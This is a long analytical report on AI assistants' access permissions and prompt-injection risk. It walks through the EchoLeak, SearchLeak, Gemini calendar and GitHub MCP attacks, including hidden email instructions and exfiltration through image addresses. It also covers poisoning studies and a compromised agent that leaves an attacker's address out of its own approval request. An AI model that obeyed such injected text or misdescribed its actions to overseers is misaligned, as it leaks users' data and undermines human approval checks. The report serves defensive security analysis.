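Huang and colleagues catalogued 21,097 servers and could start and classify 4,806 of them. They used a language model to sort these servers by purpose and to flag any that could handle files. They found that 787 of the 4,806 (16.4 per cent) could handle files although this was not among their listed purposes. They call this a coarse screening signal because many such servers have good reason to handle files. A memory server, for example, has to store its notes somewhere. The sample also covers only open-source servers that run on the user's computer, nearly all of them written in two programming languages.

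The researchers then looked for stronger evidence by testing selected tools. For each one, they inferred which folders it needed, placed fake credentials outside them, and tried to make the tool go beyond those limits. They confirmed 150 violations. In 136 of these, the tool's response contained the fake credentials, and in the other 14 there was different evidence, such as a change to a file. When the researchers confined each tool to the folders they thought it needed, the violations stopped and the tools still worked normally.

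One of the tools they tested came from Anthropic's server for Git, the version-control program that GitHub is built on. The tool was meant to add files to one repository, but it could also add files from elsewhere on the computer because its code did not check where they were. The server has since been fixed.

The 150 instances show that some tools can exceed their apparent purpose, but not how often, because Huang and colleagues chose candidates that looked suspicious and one server can account for several instances. They also did not measure how accurately they had inferred each tool's proper limits. Inferring those limits poses the same difficulty as knowing N(t) in advance.

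An administrator who grants access based on a tool's description can also be misled, because the description may not match the code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) compared the descriptions of 19,200 tools with their code and found mismatches in 1,907 of them, or 9.93 per cent. Thirty-five per cent of servers had at least one such tool. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8 per cent of the mismatches, or about 470 tools. These cases are the most relevant to excess access, because the person who connected the tool could not have learned of the side effects from its description. In the other mismatches, the tool's main function differed from its description, which does not necessarily mean that it had more access.

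*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit of the code of 2,562 MCP applications, found network operations in 1,438 of them, system operations such as starting other programs in 1,237, and file operations in 613. The researchers take these numbers as a sign of urgent risk, but the numbers only measure what the applications can access, which may be no more than their tasks need, as when a weather tool uses the network.

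Several other audits measured missing access checks. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found about 7,973 servers on the internet, 40.55 per cent of which offered their tools without authentication. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 380 of 414 servers (91.8 per cent) lacked OAuth, but some of these may still have required a key or a fixed token. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) found that 2,846 of 6,137 servers (46.4 per cent) did not properly check authorisation at each call.

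These figures describe who can use a tool, and an assistant could have only the access it needs on a server that strangers can also use. Missing checks can still widen access, because without checking each call, a server can't enforce different limits for different users. The consequences are worst for tools that run commands, and *Exposed by Design* counted 687 of these that required no credential.

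### Excess in ordinary software

Researchers have measured excess permissions more directly in conventional cloud software, because they can infer what a program needs from its code. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined 789 serverless applications, which are small programs that a cloud provider runs on demand. The applications needed an average of 2.4 permissions, but their developers had granted them an average of 683. Wildcards, which grant a whole group of permissions at once, inflate the average number granted. The medians were 9 permissions granted and 1 needed.

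Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, which found that 99.8 per cent had more privileges than they needed. They also cite one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, which found that users and programs had used only 1 per cent of their permissions. The second figure is weaker evidence of excess, because some unused permissions may be needed in an emergency.

Assistants therefore enter workplaces where broad access is already normal, and the figures for ordinary software don't measure how much worse assistants make the problem. The researchers could infer the minimum permissions a serverless application needed from its fixed code. An assistant's needs change with each request, so a comparable study would have to follow real tasks and record which permissions each one used.

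### What companies report

In September 2026, Syskit published a survey of 327 people responsible for governing Microsoft 365 at British and American organisations with at least 500 employees. Syskit sells software for managing access in Microsoft 365, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 76 per cent of the organisations had deployed or piloted an AI tool such as Copilot on their Microsoft 365 data. Only 43 per cent of respondents said they had completed a thorough review of permissions and oversharing before deployment.

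The survey also found the oversharing that critics of Copilot describe. Forty-one per cent of organisations had SharePoint sites, which hold shared documents, open to all staff without restriction, and thirty-three per cent had files shared with "Everyone". Some of these sites and files are presumably harmless, such as a holiday policy that all staff should be able to read, and the survey does not show how many contained sensitive material.

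Only 22 per cent of organisations had a formal policy on what AI agents may access, although 91 per cent were confident that they could see which agents were active and what those agents could reach. In 9 per cent of organisations, an agent could inherit all the permissions of whoever deployed it. Inheriting permissions this way can combine the drawbacks of borrowed and separate access. For example, if an IT administrator sets up an assistant for the sales department, the sales staff may be able to use the administrator's access through it.

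Respondents were similarly confident about access in general. Eighty-three per cent said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data at any moment, but only 4 per cent could produce a complete access report for an outside auditor within an hour. A company might know its permissions well and still need more than an hour to document them. However, 55 per cent would need a day or more, so some of the 83 per cent probably know less than they think.

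Ninety per cent of the organisations had experienced or suspected a security incident linked to misconfiguration or overly broad access in the previous two years, and 39 per cent had confirmed one. These figures cover incidents of any kind and do not count those involving AI assistants separately.

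## What happens when an attacker's text reaches an assistant with broad access?

An attacker's text can lead an assistant to use its permissions on the attacker's behalf. The attacker only needs a way to get text into the model's input, not a password or an account with the company. The harm depends on what the assistant can open, change and send.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file for its debugging output. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write to its own directory so it could record usage statistics there, and that directory held the billing records. One customer named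 the billing file as the debugging output file. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

The code for the debugging output was correct when Tymshare's programmers wrote it. Hardy traces the fault to the later decision to let the compiler write in its own directory. The compiler then had authority from both the customer and the company, and could not specify to the operating system which one it was using. Blocking the name of the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed, and some users had good reason to write to the compiler's directory.

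Hardy's solution is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A customer would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing file would not have a capability for it.

An office assistant is harder to fix. The compiler had separate code for statistics and for debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A language model has no such separation, so nothing in the program reliably shows whether the employee's request or a stranger's email led to a particular tool call. The credential doesn't show this either. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised, and tells security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts.

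### From a hostile email to a leaked file

Suppose the office assistant can read and send mail without approval, and can read, edit and delete files in the shared folder. An attacker posing as the supplier emails the employee about renewing the contract. The email contains a hidden instruction to find the list of what the company pays each supplier and send it to an outside address. The employee then asks the assistant to look up what the company pays this supplier and draft a reply.

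| Step | Permission the step depends on | Does the employee's task need it? |
|---|---|---|
| The search retrieves the hostile email | Reading mail from outside senders | Yes |
| The model follows the hidden instruction | None | No |
| The assistant opens the list of all suppliers' prices | Reading files other than the contract and the invoice | No |
| The assistant emails the list to the attacker | Sending mail to a new address without approval | No |

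The attack fails if the assistant can't open the price list or can't send mail by itself. Blocking all outside mail would also stop it, but then the assistant couldn't help with the supplier's email.

Even if the assistant has only the permissions it needs, a smaller version of the attack is still possible. The assistant must read the contract to do the task, and the reply will go to whoever wrote the email. It can follow a hidden instruction to mention the current price in the reply using only its permissions to read the contract and save a draft. The price leaks if the employee doesn't notice it before sending the draft.

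### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", names three features that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally (*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, 2025). In the office example, these are the shared folder, the hostile email, and the ability to send mail.

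An attacker can extract private data even if the assistant has no mail tool. If the assistant can load an image or fetch a web page, the attacker's text can make it put private data into the web address it requests, and the attacker's server records that address. A link that the user clicks can send data the same way. Willison lists 14 earlier attacks on AI products, from April 2023 to February 2025, and says that vendors promptly fixed almost all the attacks of this kind, usually by blocking the route the data took out. But a vendor can't protect a user who recreates the combination by connecting tools from different suppliers.

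Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something, for example by deleting a file. An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, for example by having a person approve its actions.

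Meta applies the rule to an imaginary Email-Bot that a spam email could hijack into forwarding its user's inbox. A developer could remove A by letting the bot process mail only from trusted senders, or B by running it in a test environment with no real data. The developer could remove C by letting the bot send only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft. An agent can also change configuration during a session. It might research a topic on the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This loss is necessary because any hostile text from the web remains in the agent's context. Parkinson and colleagues therefore count a property for the rest of the session, even after the agent gives up the permission that introduced it.

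Willison and Meta both assume that some injections will succeed, and there is good evidence for this. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) describes a study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, who attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. They adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them, although the attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero.

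### When one element is missing

Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes Meta's diagram as labeling each pair of properties "Safe". An assistant with only two of the properties is safe from the theft in the Email-Bot example, but other harms are still possible.

An assistant that reads no untrusted content can still act on a backdoor from poisoned training data or on a poisoned memory. Meta's rule applies within one session, so it would not stop an instruction the assistant saved from a stranger's email in an earlier session. Parkinson and colleagues avoid this problem in their version of the rule by assuming that the system discards the assistant's memory when the session ends, which isn't true of an assistant with long-term memory.

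An assistant that combines untrusted input (A) with the ability to change state (C) can do harm even without access to sensitive data. Willison made this point in a correction to *New prompt injection papers*, having at first welcomed the Rule of Two because the trifecta covers only data theft. For example, a hostile email could make such an assistant delete a folder of public brochures. Meta might answer that any folder worth protecting is a sensitive system and so falls under B. On that reading, A and C are safe together only if the assistant can't change anything that matters much, which is true of a test environment but of few assistants in actual use.

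An assistant that can't send or change anything can still give a false answer, and Meta says its rule does not prevent this. The forged price list from the earlier example contains no command and needs no tool. If the list also gave a false bank account number, the employee might pay the wrong account themselves.

An assistant can also satisfy the rule and still have more access than it needs. One with properties A and B might be able to read 10,000 files for a task that needs two. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that a design can still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

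### EchoLeak

In early 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot had all three elements of the trifecta, including a way to send data out that its designers had tried to block. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at the security company Aim, whose research department is now part of Cato, found the vulnerability.

The attack began with an email that anyone could send. Its text covered many common office subjects, so Copilot's search was likely to retrieve it for many questions. When an employee asked one of these questions, the email's hidden instructions directed the model to put the most sensitive information in its context into the web address of an image. The employee's browser then requested the image automatically, which sent the data out. Microsoft allowed images only from approved addresses, but one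 approved Microsoft service would fetch outside content on request, so the image request could pass through it to the attacker.

The researchers called the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to click on anything, but it worked only if the employee asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. The attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any documents Copilot had fetched.

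Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text directs the model to trusted data without the user's consent. He compares it to a program with few privileges getting a more privileged one to open files for it, much the same fault as in Hardy's compiler. Copilot didn't need permission to send mail, because displaying its answer was enough to send the data. Someone reviewing Copilot's tools might therefore have missed the danger, and Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack.

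According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim contacted Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished the patch in May, and the researchers published their report on 11 June. The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that, according to Microsoft, nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and users did not need to do anything. Ravia also says Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. Aim sold protection against such attacks, so it had a commercial interest in the story, but Microsoft's patch confirms the flaw was real.

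### SearchLeak

A year later, another security company, Varonis, found a similar leak in the same product. Its *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack in which the hostile text was in a link to a genuine Microsoft address. When the employee clicked the link, Copilot's enterprise search opened and followed the hostile text as if the employee had typed it. The "Summarize with AI" buttons that planted promotional memories got around a model's training to distrust outside text in the same way.

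Copilot then searched the employee's mailbox and put what it found into an image address. A Microsoft safeguard turned such images into harmless text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished its answer, and the browser loaded the image before then. As in EchoLeak, an approved Microsoft service, this time Bing, passed the data to an outside server.

Varonis demonstrated the attack by stealing an email's title, which can be valuable if it contains a login code. The company says the attack could also have reached meeting notes, salary files and acquisition plans, because Copilot searches with all the user's permissions. In SearchLeak, the attacker's text determined what Copilot searched for, so oversharing would have made the attack worse. If a file was accidentally open to all staff, a click by any employee with Copilot might have exposed it.

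Microsoft's advisory of 4 June, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rates SearchLeak as critical, with a score of 6.5 out of 10. The score is lower than EchoLeak's partly because the attack requires a click. The advisory lists the flaw as not exploited and fully mitigated, with no customer action required. Customers would find such an attack hard to detect because both the link and the image request go to Microsoft addresses, so the evidence that nobody was harmed comes mainly from Microsoft.

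As Willison would have expected, both patches closed a route by which data could leave, but a product may have many more. Copilot's list of approved image sources had dozens of entries at the time of EchoLeak. Varonis advises security teams to check every approved web address for services that fetch outside content on request.

### Calendar invitations and Google's Gemini

An attacker can do more when an assistant controls more than documents, as attacks on Google's Gemini assistants show. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) hid instructions in calendar invitations, emails and shared files. In a typical attack, the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, and Gemini read an instruction hidden in the title of a hostile invitation. When the user then typed something ordinary, such as "thanks", Gemini carried it out.

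The researchers made Gemini delete a calendar event, read out abuse, open the windows of a flat, turn on a boiler and start a Zoom call that streamed video of the user. They also extracted meeting titles and the subject line of an email. Reading a calendar doesn't require the access that these actions used. Google had prevented Gemini's calendar component from launching its home-control component directly, but both exchanged text with a central model that could use either. Hostile text from the calendar could therefore cause that model to open the windows.

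The paper presents 14 attack scenarios, but the researchers did not demonstrate all of them. They took the disinformation scenario from another researcher's work and described a self-spreading email attack as an extension of their own data-theft attack. They rated each scenario's risk by combining its likelihood with its likely impact, then estimated how a set of proposed defences would change the rating.

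| Risk rating | Scenarios before defences | Scenarios after defences (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 4 | 0 |
| Very high | 2 | 0 |
| High | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | 3 | 6 |
| Low | 1 | 4 |
| Very low | 0 | 4 |

The four critical scenarios were the video stream, the open windows, the stolen emails and the self-spreading attack. The paper reports that 73 per cent of the threats posed a high to critical risk, but its own counts give 10 out of 14, or 71 per cent.

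The improvement comes entirely from the likelihood scores, which average six factors, each rated from 0 to 3. The factors are equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and user interaction. For most scenarios, the scores before and after the defences were

before: (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5, "very likely"

after: (1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 ≈ 1.17, "unlikely"

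The second result is very close to 1.2, the upper limit of the "unlikely" category. Nassi and colleagues assumed that an attacker would need several months to prepare a way around the defences. If this took less than a month, the average would rise to 1.33, or "moderately likely", and all six medium risks would become high. The researchers did not repeat their attacks to test any of this, and the defences they assessed were not identical to Google's.

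The ratings also apply to a private person at home, which affects how serious the attacks appear. The researchers rated a deleted event as medium risk, since it is easy to restore, and disinformation as low risk. But their scale counts a financial loss of more than $10,000 as critical, and a false bank account number that misdirects a company's payment could easily cost that much without any data leak.

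Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Google responded by adding more confirmations for sensitive actions, handling suspicious links more strictly and improving its detection of injected instructions. Google says it tested the original attacks and many variations internally, and that it deployed the fixes to all users before the paper came out in August. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working on the real product. The researchers attacked only their own accounts, and Google mentioned no attacks on other users in its statement.

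### From a public repository into private ones

A similar attack can work without any software flaw. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) demonstrated one that began with a hostile issue in a public GitHub repository. A user's assistant read the issue while working on that repository, followed its instructions, opened private repositories and published some of their contents. Willison points out that this one MCP server supplied the whole trifecta because it could read strangers' issues, open private code and propose public changes.

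Heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the assistant could reach the private repositories because the server worked through the user's account. The server worked as designed, so correcting a line of code would not have solved the problem. With a token limited to the public repository, the assistant would have had nothing private to leak. Invariant Labs' attack was a proof of concept with no known victim.

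The same pattern later appeared in another GitHub product, Agentic Workflows. Levi reports in *GitLost* that an outsider could extract data from an organisation's private repositories by posting an issue in its public one.

Users of the MCP server could also have prevented the leak by checking each action before approving it. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, the researchers who found the attack suspected that many users would choose "always allow" instead.

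## Do people notice when an assistant has been compromised?

People often fail to notice a compromised assistant because most of its output looks normal. They can check the documents it relies on, the answers or code it produces, and the actions it asks to take, but each check covers only part of what happened.

| What the user checks | What the user can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A source | The document's text and perhaps its origin | Whether its claims are true, and which better documents the search missed |
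| An answer or a piece of code | The finished text, and what the code does when it runs | The memory, document or training data behind it, and flaws that don't affect normal use |
| An action | The request for approval | Earlier steps that needed no approval, and sometimes details of the action itself |

Some attacks finish before the user has anything to check. In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the data had already leaked by the time the user could read Copilot's answer, so recognising the attack in the reply would not have prevented the leak.

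### Judging a source

A false document is hard to spot if it is well written. In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) asked ten annotators to rate 600 documents for fluency, coherence, apparent plausibility and suspiciousness. A quarter were harmless, and the rest came in equal numbers from three attacks. Qian's own attack adjusts a relevant passage so that a search will still find it, then has a language model add the false claim in the same style. A document counted as flagged if its combined suspiciousness rating was at least 4 out of 5.

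| Documents | Fluency (out of 5) | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 4.52 | 7.3% |
| SilentRetrieval | 4.03 | 14.7% |
| PoisonedRAG | 2.83 | 56.7% |
| An older attack that ignores fluency | 1.87 | 83.3% |

The annotators mostly caught bad writing. They flagged 22 of the 150 SilentRetrieval documents and 11 of the 150 harmless ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.064). Qian rebuilt PoisonedRAG for this comparison, so the 56.7 per cent figure may not apply to the original version.

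Flags at these rates would be of little use to a company. If its document store held 1,000 documents, five of them false, reviewers would flag about 73 harmless documents and, on average, fewer than one of the false ones.

The annotators all had experience in language research, so they were probably better than most office workers at noticing odd text. But they judged only whether a document looked plausible and didn't check its claims. An employee who already knows what the company pays a supplier could reject even a fluent forgery, but one who asks the assistant because they don't know the price would have to check the contract.

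Qian also asked three volunteers with Wikipedia editing experience whether passages would survive an initial review on the site. They thought 78 per cent of the SilentRetrieval passages would, compared with 34 per cent of the PoisonedRAG passages. Nobody submitted the passages to Wikipedia, so these figures reflect only the volunteers' opinions.

### Judging an answer

Users who doubt an answer can look it up, but many don't. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. Participants could use other sources, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some checked every answer and others checked none. Whether they checked depended more on their existing trust in chatbots than on anything about the answer. They also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot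 had a warm, friendly style.

Participants who consulted another AI system tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not. A second assistant is less likely to help against a poisoned web page, because it may retrieve the same page.

People can learn to distrust a bad assistant if they find out when it is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an adviser, usually a language model, that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, they followed the accurate model 67 per cent of the time and the consistently wrong one 21 per cent of the time. Without this feedback, the consistently wrong model persuaded them 48 per cent of the time and the accurate one 38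 per cent, so they had not learned to tell the two apart.

A poisoned assistant should be harder to catch than one that is always wrong, because it may give good answers until it meets a trigger or a false document. In a similar part of the first experiment, the model argued for the right answer in four discussions, then for a wrong one with 24 of the participants. It still persuaded them at a rate well above chance, although the researchers had chosen a question on which each participant was unsure. Feedback therefore helps people recognise a bad adviser, but it can also build trust that an attacker later exploits. In an office, feedback may also come too late, since an employee who sends a payment to a false bank account might hear nothing until the real supplier complains.

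### Judging code

Insecure code often runs without errors, so a programmer who tests an assistant's code by running it may not notice the problem. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh et al., 2023) reports a study of 30 professional developers, split into three groups of ten. One group had a code-completion tool, which suggests the next piece of code as the developer types. Another had a code-generation tool, which writes code from a description. The third had no AI tool. Without the developers' knowledge, both tools used a model that the researchers had poisoned to suggest insecure code when ordinary programming terms appeared.

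The table shows how often the finished code contained each flaw. The figures in brackets give the share of developers whose flaw came from a poisoned suggestion.

| Flaw | No tool | Code completion | Code generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 44% | 80% (40%) | 100% (90%) |
| Weak encryption mode | 11% | 30% (30%) | 80% (80%) |
| Database query open to SQL injection | 90% | 80% (30%) | 90% (90%) |
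| System command open to injection | 20% | 50% (30%) | 70% (70%) |

Developers with the code-generation tool accepted the poisoned code 70 to 90 per cent of the time. These rates overstate the damage the poisoning did in the database task, because nine in ten developers without a tool made the same mistake. The poisoning seems to have made the most difference to the encryption mode. Developers without a tool usually copied the mode from web pages and official documentation, which happened to recommend a secure one.

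Most users of the code-generation tool skimmed the code and checked only that it did what the task required. The 12 security specialists in the study were not clearly better at avoiding the poisoned code, and some said they had concentrated on finishing in time. In a separate survey by Oh and colleagues, 91.9 per cent of respondents did not know of poisoning attacks on such tools. The groups were small and the tools are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products.

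Developers may miss security flaws even when they know their code will be checked for them. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers knew that the researchers would assess security. None of them wrote a fully secure program, with or without the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and many didn't realise that their code was insecure. Nobody had poisoned Copilot for this test, so the result reflects how hard such flaws are to notice even without an attacker.

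*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) looks more closely at how such checks fail. In the study, 36 people supervised a coding agent on six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic tests but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a recorded result. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

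In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the required tests, but often it could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of a defect and misread it.

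Participants fixed 10 of 36 defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing how their first solutions performed. This is consistent with the benefit of feedback in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, although practice may also have helped. A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This evidence is weak because only six people had the second sequence. If the pattern holds, it would help a backdoor go unnoticed, because users have little reason to stay alert when a model nearly always works correctly.

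Showing people more of an agent's work doesn't necessarily help them notice its errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 participants. In one case, the agent's log recorded three items in a shopping basket, and the participant believed it although the browser showed only two. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before.

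### What a 93 per cent approval rate means

Checking an action before it happens should be safer than inspecting the result, if the person reads the request. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts, and that constant prompting leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Parkinson and colleagues cite the same figure to argue that users will tend to approve broad increases in access so they can get on with their work.

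The 93 per cent does not prove that users were careless. The overall approval rate combines two others:

approval rate = h × a_h + (1 − h) × a_s

Here h is the share of requests that are harmful, a_h is the share of harmful requests the user approves, and a_s is the share of harmless requests the user approves. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 requests, five of them harmful, so h is 0.005.

| | Careful user | Careless user |
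|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests approved | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Harmless requests approved | 930 of 995 | 925 of 995 |
| Overall approval rate | 93% | 93% |

The careful and careless users have identical approval rates, although the careful user stops every harmful request and the careless user stops none. Harmful requests are so rare here that they can change the overall rate by at most half a percentage point. A user should approve nearly all requests when nearly all are harmless, and one who approved only 93 per cent of these would have rejected dozens of harmless ones. To judge how well user approval works as a check, we need to know a_h, the approval rate for harmful requests.

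### How often people approve a harmful action

Anthropic later measured this share directly in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester chose. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it, so a_h was 86.4 per cent. At that rate, the user in the example above would approve about four of the five harmful requests.

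Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain this decline, but Anthropic does not report whether it placed the commands at random, and testers who got through many prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start. Fatigue cannot explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83 per cent of dangerous commands even early in a session.

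The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a real attacker would try to make the request look routine. Anthropic also had an interest in the comparison, because it published the result to justify replacing most approval prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

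Evidence from real use is less direct. Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. The share among all sessions would presumably be much lower.

Many users also turn off some or all of the approval prompts, which removes the protection they offer. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had at some point either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. These figures support what the researchers behind the GitHub attack suspected, that many users would choose "always allow".

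Even a user who reads the approval prompt may not see what the assistant is about to do. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a compromised agent that emails a report to the user's boss and secretly copies in an attacker. If the agent writes the approval request itself, it can leave out the extra recipient, whereas a request generated from the actual email would list both. Fifteen language models reviewed both versions, and all of them approved the agent's description and refused the request that listed both recipients. The study did not test people, who might overlook an address even when it is on the screen.

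### Where human checking helps

People seem to give more thought to a few substantial decisions than to a stream of small ones. Anthropic found that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Developers may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the 39 per cent does not measure how often people catch danger. It does show that users don't approve everything by reflex, and it gives some support for having assistants ask less often and more specifically. For example, a user can judge "Send the current price list to this new outside address?" more easily than the fortieth request to run a command.

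Approval also limits how fast an assistant can do damage. If a user takes ten seconds to approve each email, a hijacked assistant can send at most 360 an hour, and only while the user keeps clicking. An assistant that sends without asking could forward an entire mailbox overnight. Approval slows the assistant even if the user doesn't read the emails, but it does little against an attack that needs only one.

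Even poor checking can expose an attack on many people. Suppose ten users each receive the same dangerous request and each has a 13.6 per cent chance of refusing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is

1 − 0.864¹⁰ ≈ 0.77

At the 5 per cent rate that testers managed late in a session, it would still be about 0.40. A refusal protects only the person who refuses, unless they report what they saw and someone acts on the report. An attacker who targets a single employee doesn't face this risk.

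Human checking works best when a mistake can still be undone. A reviewer who finds a false price in a draft can correct it, and a developer can reverse a bad edit with version control, which keeps earlier copies of the code. A payment or a leaked file may be impossible to recover, so the user's attention is most valuable just before the assistant sends money or files. Anthropic has made its automated check the default but still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that run a company's live services.

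## How can an assistant's access be limited without stopping its work?

A company can limit an assistant's access by granting permissions for each task and enforcing them in software that the model cannot change. Deciding how much to grant is hard because broad access leaves excess permissions for an attacker to use, while narrow access makes some tasks fail and interrupts the user with requests for more.

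### What a tight limit costs

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured this trade-off for an invented company with six departments. The dataset contains 600 office tasks, each labelled with the permissions it needs out of a possible 15, and each permission has a risk weight from 1 to 3. Limiting each department's agent to the permissions its staff might ever need removed 27.9 per cent of the risk-weighted access. Adding a small language model that read each task and predicted which permissions it needed raised the reduction to 84.4 per cent.

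However, the predictions also left 21 of the 100 test tasks without a permission they needed. At that rate, an employee who gives the assistant 20 tasks a day would see about four fail or stop to ask for access. The 84.4 per cent figure includes these mistaken removals, so a system that removed every permission would score 100 per cent.

Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for practical use. A model had to withhold necessary permissions from fewer than 10 per cent of tasks, and its average precision (the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed) had to reach 0.90. Noyan tried the small model and Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, at six settings each, and none of the 12 combinations met both conditions. In the main comparison, Claude withheld necessary permissions from only 11 per cent of tasks but left nearly twice as much weighted excess as the small model.

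With the prediction model switched off, banning dangerous combinations of permissions removed only 11.5 to 13.6 per cent of the weighted access in three departments, and it also blocked 6 to 31 per cent of their legitimate tasks.

### Four places for a limit

Suppose a company wants to stop its office assistant from sending mail. It can put this limit in four places.

| Place | The limit | How it can fail |
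|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions | The prompt forbids sending mail | The model ignores the rule or follows a hostile instruction instead |
| The model's training | Training rewards the model for using only the access a task needs | The model meets a situation that its training did not cover |
| A checkpoint between the model and its tools | Software hides the send tool and refuses any call to it | The rules allow too much, or the assistant has a route around the checkpoint |
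| The resource | The mail server gives the assistant's account no right to send | The assistant can use another account that has this right |

The first two limits work only if the model behaves as intended, while the other two work even when an attacker controls everything the model writes. Nadim Abdo, a Microsoft vice-president, argues for the latter kind in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted'*, saying that a model should not be its own security authority.

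### Rules in the prompt

Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, tested how well models obey written access rules. Each of 200 tasks tempted the model to use a tool outside its role. In one, an analytics agent received a message, supposedly from the chief financial officer, demanding an urgent refund. Without filtering, the model could see between 71 and 182 tools, many of them forbidden. In one version, the prompt listed every permitted tool and forbade the rest. In another, software removed the forbidden tools before the model saw the list. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

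| Model | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Forbidden tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |

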